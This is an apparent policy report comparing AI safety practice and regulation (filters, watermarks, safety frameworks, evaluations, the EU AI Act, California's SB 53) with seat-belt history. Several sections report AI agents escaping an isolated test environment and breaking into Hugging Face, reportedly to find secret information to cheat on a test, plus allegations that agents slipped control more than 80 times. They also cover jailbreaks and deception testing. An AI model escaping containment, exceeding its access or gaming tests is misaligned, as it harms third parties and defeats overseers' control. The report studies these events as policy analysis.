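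Filters also make mistakes. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, compared several commercial filters and found that stronger security often made a product less usable. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the filters they tested, but simple arithmetic supports their finding. In an invented example where one request in 1,000 is harmful and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones, the filter would block 9,990 harmless requests and at most 1,000 harmful ones out of every million. Most of the users it blocked would have done nothing wrong, and they might try a competitor.

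The supply of free filters has grown quickly. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists at least eleven open filter models, including five versions of Llama Guard and others from Google and Nvidia. The first Llama Guard was trained on 13,997 examples, while a filter from 2026 was trained on 2.8 million.

Use is much harder to measure. Download counts are a poor measure of it, because one company's automated systems may download the same file thousands of times, while another company downloads it once and uses it to protect millions of people. Many downloads come from researchers who only want to test the filter. The counts also omit products that use a closed service such as OpenAI Moderation, which *LiteLMGuard* (2025) describes as a proprietary filter.

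The gap matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Preference training changes the model's parameters, so its effects come with the download. A filter is a separate program, and whoever runs the model has to add it.

### Whether the law requires training or filters

The EU now comes close to requiring preference training and filters for one narrow purpose. Since 2 December 2026 its AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people who have not consented. According to *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a briefing from the Irish law firm William Fry, the ban covers a general-purpose tool that can foreseeably produce such material without significant technical modification, unless adequate safeguards reliably prevent this.

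The law's introductory text lists possible safeguards, including refusal training, output filtering, cleaning the training data and detecting abuse. A company can choose other measures if they work. According to William Fry, a company that relied only on its terms of use would struggle to show that its safeguards were adequate. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

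### How content marking works

The simplest mark is a note in a file's metadata, the information stored alongside an image or recording. C2PA, a free standard from an industry coalition, adds a cryptographic signature so anyone can check who wrote the note and whether somebody has altered it. The note can still be lost, because social media platforms often strip metadata from uploads to save bandwidth or protect privacy, and a screenshot does not copy it.

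A watermark is part of the content itself. Google introduced its SynthID watermark for images in 2023 and later extended it to text, audio and video. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* reported that SynthID had marked more than 20 billion items.

Google published the text version, SynthID-Text, in 2024 and released code for it. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) explain the method in *Watermarks Without Verification*. A language model normally picks each word at random from the likely candidates. SynthID-Text draws several candidates, scores each one using a secret key and the preceding words, and runs a tournament in which the higher score wins. Someone with the key can later recompute the scores and check whether high ones appear unusually often.

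In a simplified version, suppose that "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely to come next. The model draws two candidates, and the key gives each word a score of 0 or 1 with equal probability. Half the time both candidates are the same word, and its score averages 0.5. Otherwise the word with the higher score is chosen, and its score averages 0.75. The overall average is therefore 0.625, compared with 0.5 in unmarked text. Neither word becomes more likely overall, because each is equally likely to get the higher score.

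After 100 such choices, a marked text should score about 62.5 and an unmarked one about 50, with a standard deviation of 5. That gap would rarely arise by chance. After 25 choices, the expected scores are 15.6 and 12.5, which are much harder to tell apart. Where only one word can come next, as in much computer code, the key cannot affect the choice, so it leaves no trace.

### What marking costs

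Nemecek and colleagues tested the published version of the SynthID-Text watermark on two open-weight models. For each of 500 questions, they generated a watermarked answer, an unwatermarked one, and a second unwatermarked one with different random numbers. On several measures of quality, the watermark changed the answers no more than the new random numbers did.

They also gave each model 364 programming problems. One model solved 61.8% of them with the watermark and 61.4% without. The other solved 60.7% with it and 63.8% without, a small drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. The watermark therefore makes almost no difference to a writer, but a programmer may get perhaps three fewer correct programs in 100.

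Detection was the weaker part. With false alarms limited to 1%, the detector caught 39% of marked prose passages 200 tokens long and 56 to 59% of those 400 tokens long. On code, it did barely better than guessing. The test used a simple detector, and companies' own detectors may do better.

OpenAI built a text watermark too, but said in 2024 that it had decided not to release it. It was worried that even a low error rate would wrongly flag a lot of text at a large scale, and about the effect on people who write in a second language and rely more on AI for help. It also thought the mark was too easy to remove. These concerns are reasonable, but OpenAI's customers also include students and employees who want to hide their use of AI, and a watermark gives them a reason to choose an assistant without one.

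### How many image generators marked their output

For *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 widely used image generators before the EU's marking duty took effect. They found most of them through Google, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models. They made at least two pictures with each generator, one of them an obvious fake, such as Donald Trump in a McDonald's. Then they searched the files, the documentation and any available code for marks.

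Only 19 of the 50 generators (38%) used a mark that software could read, and five of those marked only some of their pictures. The table counts these five as generators that mark their pictures.

| Kind of generator | Tested | With a machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own product with its own model | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| App connected to another company's model | 15 | 6 (40%) |
| Open model or app on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 (20%) |
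| App under its own brand, model undisclosed | 15 | 3 (20%) |

The most common mark was metadata, which 12 generators used, five of them following the C2PA standard. Eight generators used invisible watermarks, though the true number may be a little higher because Rijsbosch and colleagues could test files for only the two kinds with public detectors.

Lack of access does not easily explain the low shares in the last two rows. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, whose open models many of these apps use, build a free watermarking library into some of their models. Yet many apps based on these models produced pictures without the watermark, which had been lost somewhere between the model's developer and the finished app. All five of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face also produced pictures without it when people used them through the site's own test window.

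Visible labels were rarer still. Nine generators put one on their pictures, and five of those let users remove it by ticking a box or paying for a subscription. Those that charged for removal were treating an unlabeled picture as the better product.

Some of the ten companies with their own models refused to make the fake picture of Trump. The refusals show that these companies had a safeguard, but not whether it was a filter or training.

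### How many platforms showed a label

A mark in a file helps ordinary viewers only if the platform showing the file reads the mark and displays a label. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, tested this in October 2025 by publishing 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, whose owners had all promised labels. The platforms labeled 169 of the posts, or 33%. Pinterest labeled the largest share, 55%. TikTok labeled only content made with its own tool.

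In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 new images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images (14%). Every platform except Instagram had improved before the EU and California duties applied, though the companies already knew the duties were coming.

One problem was that companies used different marks and did not read each other's. Meta's image tool writes its mark in a format from the IPTC, a standards body for the news media. Instagram recognized some of these images as AI-made, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta sits on the steering committee of the C2PA coalition, yet Indicator found that Meta's tool apparently did not add C2PA records. Free standards did not solve this problem because there were several and each company could choose.

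### The marking laws

China acted first, with rules that took effect on 1 September 2025 and require AI services to label what they generate, both visibly and in the metadata. According to Indicator's guide to AI labels, the rules also require platforms to check for AI-made content and label it, whereas regulators elsewhere have mostly dealt with the companies that make the generators. Indicator's audits did not cover platforms inside China, so they cannot show how well these rules work.

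In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires anyone who provides an AI system that generates text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognize it. The marks must be effective, robust and compatible with other systems, as far as this is technically feasible. William Fry gives two starting dates:

- 2 August 2026 for systems that came on the market from that day
- 2 December 2026 for systems that were already on the market

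The fines go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Since 2 August, organizations that publish deepfakes have also had to disclose that the content is artificial.

The duty falls on the company that offers the finished app, even if it did not develop the model. Free and open-source systems are not exempt. The law therefore covers the apps where Rijsbosch and colleagues found the fewest marks, but regulators may struggle to fine a small app maker on another continent. Only three of the 40 generators that the researchers found through search results and the App Store came from companies in the EU.

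Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, they should generally put at least two kinds of mark on everything except text, and a watermark on text of 200 tokens or more. At 200 tokens, the simple detector in Nemecek and colleagues' test missed about six in ten marked passages.

By 18 November 2026, 103 organizations had signed the code's section for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Midjourney, Stability AI and xAI are not on the list, so they must show in some other way that they meet the law.

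California's AI Transparency Act has applied since 2 August 2026 to companies whose AI generators have at least a million monthly users. Like the EU rules, it also covers detection. It requires these companies to offer the public a free tool that recognizes content from their own systems.

### What has changed since the duties began

The clearest change is in text watermarking. Google had watermarked Gemini's text since 2024 without a legal duty, but no other large developer had followed. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude models would carry a version of Google's watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) states, "We’re implementing watermarking to comply with the EU AI Act." The method had been public for almost two years by then, and Anthropic says it doesn't make the model more expensive to run.

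Anthropic watermarks Claude's text everywhere because it has no reliable way yet to limit this to Europe. Similarly, American car makers fitted seat belts in every state once about half the states required them.

OpenAI adopted the SynthID watermark at about the same time. It began adding the watermark to its images in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*. It extended the watermark to audio on 31 July, two days before the EU duty began, according to Mynavi News' *Claude「不可視のウオーターマーク」に利用者反発、解約報告も* (2026). The timing suggests that the law influenced OpenAI too, but the company may have had other reasons.

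Some of Anthropic's customers objected because they feared that a client or employer would take their own writing for AI work if Claude had corrected or translated it. Mynavi News counts at least four paying users who said in the first two weeks that they had canceled, and dozens more who said so later. Anthropic says that cancellations have not risen significantly. *Claude watermark backlash drives users to cancel subscriptions* (Shah, 2026) reports that some former customers moved to services that do not mark their text in the same way. Switching should become harder as the other companies that signed the code add their own watermarks.

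Compliance with the duty to provide detectors was poor at first. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights organization WITNESS looked at 13 companies large enough for California's law to apply. Seven had no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognized every test image from its own generator. The test took place within days of the deadline, so some of the seven may have been late.

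No one appears to have repeated the 50-generator audit since August, so the effect of the EU duty on image generators is still unknown. Most of those generators were already on the market and had until 2 December to comply.

Text watermarks are even harder for outsiders to check. Nemecek and colleagues point out that Anthropic and Google have not released matching texts with and without the watermark, or disclosed whether they switch it off for predictable text such as code. Anthropic had promised a public detector but had not released one when it announced its watermark. Until outsiders can test the watermarks, a regulator has to take the company's word that its text carries a working one.

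Enforcement is uncertain too. Dagens PS's *2 december* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports that the agency that checks content marks in Sweden has this task only until 31 December 2026. It then becomes part of a new agency whose instructions do not mention supervision under the AI Act. West Germany required seat belts without fining anyone, and eight years later about four in ten people still rode without one.

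### Whether the method helps the seller

Preference training made assistants easier to sell, and companies adopted it although no law required them to. Text watermarks don't benefit most buyers. OpenAI did not release its watermark, and Anthropic adopted one when the law required it. Preference training and watermarking were both free to copy and cheap to run, so neither access nor cost explains the difference in adoption very well.

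Google's early use of watermarks is an exception, but Google may have benefited in other ways. Rijsbosch and colleagues mention two reasons for a large company to mark its output. Models tend to get worse if developers train them on AI-made content, so a company that collects training data from the internet has reason to recognize its own output. Companies that run large platforms may also be liable under EU law for harmful content that spreads on them. Both reasons apply to Google, which develops models and owns YouTube.

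A small app maker that does neither has little to gain from a mark, and its customers may want pictures that pass as real. This fits the audit, in which eight of the ten companies with their own models marked their output, compared with three of the 15 apps that did not disclose their model. The groups are small and differ in other ways. For example, a large company has more engineers to add a mark and a more valuable reputation to protect.

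It is harder to tell whether sellers gain from using filters. Filters help a seller whose business customers want to avoid embarrassing answers, but hurt one whose users resent being blocked. The stronger effect probably depends on the product, and nobody can check without figures on use. Researchers could send the same clearly forbidden requests to 50 products built on open-weight models and count the refusals, much as Rijsbosch and colleagues counted marks. But users cannot tell whether a refusal comes from a filter or from the model's training, so the researchers would also need developers to disclose whether they had installed a filter.

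## How far AI developers test and report before and after the law requires it

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a product has a filter, but developers publish many of their safety tests. The largest companies began testing models for dangerous abilities and publishing plans for dealing with those abilities before any law required it. California has required such plans since January 2026. Companies must also follow their plans under the California law, but they can decide most of the content.

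### What a safety test can show

Evaluators usually give a model a series of questions or tasks and study its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. They may test what the model can do, for example in hacking or biology, or whether it lies and does things nobody asked for. A developer that finds a dangerous ability may train the model to refuse requests that involve it, or postpone the release.

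Before testing a model, testers often turn off some of its safeguards, because a model that refuses to plan a cyberattack may still be able to plan one. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this when they tested each other's models in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's reasoning models behaved as well as its own or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed some worrying behavior, especially when users asked for help with misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but weaker at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training.

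Testing without safeguards can be dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the agents were looking for secret information to help them cheat on the test.

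A clean result is also less reassuring than it looks. Suppose testers hold 1,000 conversations with a model and see no dangerous answer. If the true rate of dangerous answers were 0.3%, the chance of seeing none would be:

(1 − 0.003)^1,000 = about 5%

The testers can therefore be fairly confident only that the rate is below 0.3%. That would still allow 3,000 dangerous answers in a million conversations a day. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether results hold outside the settings tested.

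### Inspect and Petri

Developers can download good testing software for free. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, released one such program, Inspect, in 2024. A tester supplies the tasks, a procedure for attempting them, and a way to score the answers. Inspect then runs the same test on any number of models and records each step. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, replaced its own testing software with Inspect, and the British evaluator Apollo Research adopted it too.

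Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, automates more of the work. The tester writes a short instruction, for example to find out whether a model will hide a mistake from its user. An AI model called the auditor creates a situation and plays the user, while the model under test responds. Another model, the judge, scores the conversation for deception and other bad behavior. Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 leading models with 111 instructions. The UK institute was among the tool's early users.

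These examples show that specialists use the tools, but nobody seems to have counted how many ordinary developers do. Much of the alignment tax remains even when the software is free, because a developer still needs people who can write realistic tasks and check the judge's mistakes, and may have to delay a release if the tests reveal a problem.

### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven American AI companies voluntarily promised the White House that they would test models before release, partly through outside experts, and protect model weights, the parameters a thief would need to run a stolen model. By August 2024, 16 companies had made these commitments, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. That month OpenAI and Anthropic also agreed to give the US government's AI Safety Institute access to major new models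 before and after their release.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies against a detailed list of criteria, counting only what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

The low security score may be too harsh, since a company has good reason to keep details of its defenses from thieves. But outsiders can take little reassurance from a promise they cannot check.

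In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. In a framework, a developer states which dangerous abilities it tests for, what result it would consider too dangerous, and what it would then do. For example, a developer might promise to add stronger filters and tighter security before releasing a model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon.

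Twenty companies eventually made the Seoul promise, but METR counted only 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025. A large minority had therefore not kept the promise, though a short document would have been enough. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft had all published frameworks. The Chinese developers Zhipu (now Z.ai), which signed at the summit, and MiniMax and 01.AI, which joined later, were not on METR's list.

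Many of the published frameworks were weak. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), researchers at the French nonprofit SaferAI graded the 12 on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company could have reached 52% by copying the best practice from each of the others' frameworks, which were public and free to read.

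### How developers compare

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight developers on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, and Google DeepMind received a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba all received grades in the D range.

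The institute's campaigning is a reason to be cautious about the absolute grades, but it doesn't explain why some companies got better grades than others. Nationality doesn't explain this well either, because two American companies did about as badly as the Chinese ones.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much developers disclose about their models, including safety. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall in the average may be due to new questions and newly covered companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Still, the scores don't show that voluntary disclosure was steadily improving just before the first laws took effect.

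In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed domestic safety commitments that covered testing. DeepSeek added safety results to the version of its R1 paper published in *Nature* in 2025. This suggests that peer reviewers can sometimes obtain information that a company left out of its own report.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had gone further than most companies when it promised, in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause the development of more capable models if its safeguards were not adequate. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

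The new condition makes commercial sense. If Anthropic paused for six months while its rivals continued, it could lose customers without making the world's most advanced models any safer. But a leading company will usually have close rivals, so the pledge now lapses when keeping it could lose the company customers. The new version also adds regular risk reports and a published safety roadmap, so Anthropic gave up a promise about its conduct but promised to disclose more.

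### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents broke into other organizations' systems, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Within days, OpenAI pledged to do the same. The evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could watch training and talk to staff, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An ordinary pre-release test shows how a finished model behaves, but an evaluator inside the company could also find out why it behaves that way and whether managers ignored a warning.

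Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Faculty does not meet. Anthropic will pay for Faculty's work, but it is also discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own money.

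The companies and evaluators then disagreed about publication. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that, on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Both companies feared that evaluators might reveal trade secrets.

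Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it removes confidential information but does not seek to approve the whole text, and that evaluators may say whether it made major cuts. Companies have legitimate reasons to protect trade secrets, but the details they want to protect can be the same ones that readers need to judge a risk.

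OpenAI was slower to act on its pledge. In October it was still finalizing contracts, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. It had also just fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI denied.

By late autumn, one company had named an embedded evaluator and the other had promised details. No embedded evaluator seems to have published a report. That is reasonable after two or three months, but nobody can yet judge whether the evaluators are independent in practice.

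### What the new laws require

The American seat belt rule of 1968 required manufacturers to adopt a particular safeguard, belts in specified seats. The main AI safety laws mostly require companies to say what they do about safety, though they also include some duties to test, report and reduce risk.

| Law | In force | Main duties of the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Test the most powerful models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents |
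| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and comply with it, report critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Passed in 2026 | Publish a safety framework, have outside auditors check safety |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an emerging consensus in the American laws, which all center on implementing and publishing frameworks. SB 315 is the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU.

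SB 53 covers developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Those with revenue above $500 million a year have the most duties. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the company sets its danger thresholds, tests whether its models reach them and applies safeguards. Before releasing a new model, the company must also publish a report that includes the results of its safety assessments.

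Compliance is the most important of these duties because it lets the state enforce a voluntary promise. But each company writes its own promise, as if each car maker in 1968 had written its own belt standard and the government had fined car makers only for breaking their own standards. A car maker that promised three-point belts in every seat would have risked a fine if one was missing, so it would have been safer to promise only "appropriate restraints". SB 53 also lets companies weaken their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

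The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about 18 hours, so the fine alone is unlikely to stop a company that expects a large profit from an early release. Bad publicity and the risk of further lawsuits may matter more.

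The EU can fine a large company up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or about 11 days' revenue, the same maximum as for unmarked content. The EU rules require developers to reduce serious risks as well as describe them. As with content marking, developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed this code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

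The computing thresholds leave out some capable models. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens. By DeepSeek's own figures, its V3 model of December 2024 used:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek trained V3 with about a thirtieth of the computing that California's threshold requires, and a third of the 10^25 operations at which the EU presumes a model to be among the most powerful. Yet V3 competed with leading American models of its time. Later Chinese models may be large enough to meet these thresholds, but a threshold based on computing favors any developer that learns to train a strong model with less computing.

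### Practice before and after SB 53

Most of the companies that SB 53 clearly covers had published a framework before the law took effect, just as American car makers fitted front lap belts before the federal rule, so the duty to publish changed less for them than it would have for a newcomer. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability that officials can enforce.

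Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025, days before the law required one. Two months later, it dropped its pledge to pause. A legal duty to publish a plan evidently does not stop a company from dropping a stronger voluntary promise.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made the first public allegation of a breach of SB 53. It claimed that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had treated as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or acting on its own, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

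OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The dispute shows how hard it is to enforce a standard that the regulated company wrote. OpenAI may have meant this, but if companies can rely on intentions they didn't write down, the public can learn little from their published frameworks.

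### The attack that companies did not have to report

The Hugging Face attack tested SB 53's reporting duty. The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone could soon die or suffer serious injury. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), most incidents count only if they involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about. A catastrophic risk means something like 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

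Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California said the attack did not meet this threshold. Hundreds of agents had attacked another company for about two and a half days, but nobody had died or been injured. The public learned about OpenAI's role because OpenAI voluntarily announced it on 21 July, which was more than the law required.

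On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give full details. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack.

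No court has yet decided whether these claims are true. OpenAI says that it has published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that every major AI company has found the same problem, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The front page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are far older than SB 53 and apply to all businesses. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up profits from the practices he calls risky. That could cost OpenAI much more than a $1 million fine. General laws can therefore put pressure on a company where a disclosure law does not, but only after the damage is done. OpenAI also could not have learned from these laws which safeguards it needed.

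OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wanted the law to require companies to monitor models during training and testing for behavior that could breach another company's security. OpenAI had opposed a stricter California bill in 2024. The attack may have changed its mind, but it also had a commercial reason to support the change, because it now had to pay for better monitoring anyway and a law would make its competitors pay too.

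### Too early to measure an effect

No developer seems to have paid a penalty under SB 53 or the EU rules for general-purpose models. This is weak evidence of whether companies obey them, because SB 53 has applied for less than a year and the EU has been able to fine developers only since August. New York's law has not yet taken effect. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said in February that it was too soon to judge the law.

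*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53's approach. It argues that AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could soon be out of date, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. A disclosure law gives the government evidence for later rules. After finishing their work on the report, one author joined Anthropic and one adviser joined OpenAI, but this does not affect whether the argument is sound.

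The weak point is verification, because a government can learn from a company's report only if the report is accurate and covers the incidents that matter. The reporting duty did not cover the largest known incident. The Carnegie report calls for California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

Researchers could measure the laws' effect much as traffic researchers measured belt use. They could list every developer above the legal threshold and check whether each new model has a published framework and test results. They could also count how many companies had outside testing and how many delayed a release because of what the tests found. Published documents alone would be a poor measure, because a company can publish a thorough test report and release the model regardless of what the tests found.

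### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, and NPR describes it as a sign that no federal regulation is coming for now.

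Companies had already promised outside testing in the 2023 commitments. The new accord goes further in one respect, since an auditor would assess a company's safety practices as well as its models. But CNBC notes that nobody has settled who will pay the evaluators, how much they will see or whom they will report to. The accord also does not bind a Chinese developer or an American company that did not sign.

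A voluntary promise can work if outsiders can see who keeps it, as they could with the automatic braking commitment. It would be cheap to publish a list showing which of the six companies had an auditor, what the auditor examined and whether the company cut anything from the report. Without such a list, a signatory could hire a friendly firm to review a minor procedure and claim to have kept its promise.

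Even good evaluators depend on the companies for access and future work. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A company that can choose its evaluator may prefer a lenient one, which gives evaluators a reason to be lenient.

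### California's proposed safeguards

In November 2026, a panel of four experts appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended much stricter rules. The state, rather than each company, would set the minimum standards, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Companies would need independent testing during training as well as before release. The state would license the auditors and might assign them to companies, making it harder for a company to choose a lenient one.

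Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and more kinds of incident would count. They would also have to show that they could shut down their models, and state officials could order a shutdown in an emergency. The ability to shut down a model is a specific safeguard that every covered developer would need, much as every new car needed a belt, whereas a company writes its own framework.

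Several of these ideas have been proposed before. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and several of the largest AI developers fiercely opposed it. SB 53 was the compromise that followed. The new proposals are recommendations, and companies would not have to comply unless the legislature passed them.

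## Where the comparison between belts and AI safety methods holds and fails

Writers on AI policy have used car safety to argue for legal requirements, for government rewards and for leaving the industry alone. They mostly agree on the history but disagree about which part of it resembles AI.

### Published comparisons

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published a few months before the state passed SB 53, presents the seat belt as evidence that safety need not hinder innovation. A car with belts still takes people where they want to go, and belt laws did not make American car makers less competitive or cars unaffordable. The report concludes that AI can also thrive under regulation, provided the rules don't impair its useful functions. But it notes that AI changes many times faster than cars did and that computing crosses borders more easily. It adds that nobody can opt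 out of AI's effects on society, whereas drivers can greatly reduce their own risk by buckling up.

A seat belt takes little away from a drive except some comfort, but an AI filter that blocks harmless requests takes away part of what the customer paid for. The argument therefore applies only to AI safety methods that leave useful functions intact.

In *Catalytic Regulation*, the law professor Arbel (2026) writes that "American AI needs its Volvo moment." He wants tax credits for safety research, preference in government purchasing, and public awards, partly because he sees little political appetite in Washington for mandates. He also thinks mandates would be hard to write: "We do not yet have the three-point seat belt for AI."

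Volvo's history supports his argument less than he suggests. The belt helped build Volvo's reputation, but very few new American cars had a three-point belt before the federal rules. Sweden is a better precedent for rewards, because a state-owned company there bought belts and the authorities tested them.

Two other comparisons recall Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*. *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* (2026), a blog post, points out that car makers called each safety requirement premature and said customers would choose safety features if they wanted them. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), named after a common measure of a model's accuracy, argues that AI safety should focus on harms that are already happening, especially to marginalized people. It also argues that a model's safety depends on the system around it. Belts similarly depended on the strength of the car's body.

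*Beyond "Hallucinations"* (2025) says that cars became truly safe only when society also insisted on training drivers, and that AI users need similar training. Users may well need it, but the history of seat belts is discouraging, because years of education barely raised belt use, which rose within months once laws required it.

Opponents of regulation also use the comparison. An opinion piece in RealClearMarkets (2023) argues that federal rules will delay the invention of AI's "seatbelt" because companies will spend their time and money satisfying regulators. Volvo did invent its belt without a mandate, but American drivers went unprotected for the next 25 years even though the belt existed. *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that policy should follow real-world results rather than speculative fears. That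 approach is sensible for car crashes, which are frequent and limited in size, but poor for an AI disaster that might happen only once.

### Who is harmed and who decides

A driver who doesn't wear a belt mostly endangers themselves, but when an AI developer leaves out a safeguard, the victims are often people who never used its product. Someone who appears in a fake intimate image did not choose the image generator, and Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI isolated its agents.

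Developers are therefore less likely to adopt safeguards voluntarily, because they pay for protection that mostly benefits others. Requirements are also easier to justify, because a developer that endangers outsiders can't use the argument available to opponents of wearing laws, that they were risking only their own lives. Developers already have a commercial reason to prevent failures that hurt their own customers, such as bad medical advice.

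AI safety methods also need fewer people to cooperate than seat belts did. Millions of drivers had to decide whether to buckle up on every trip, whereas a developer decides once to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and the training then affects every conversation. In this respect AI safety is more like installing belts than wearing them, so the long struggle to change drivers' habits is less relevant to it.

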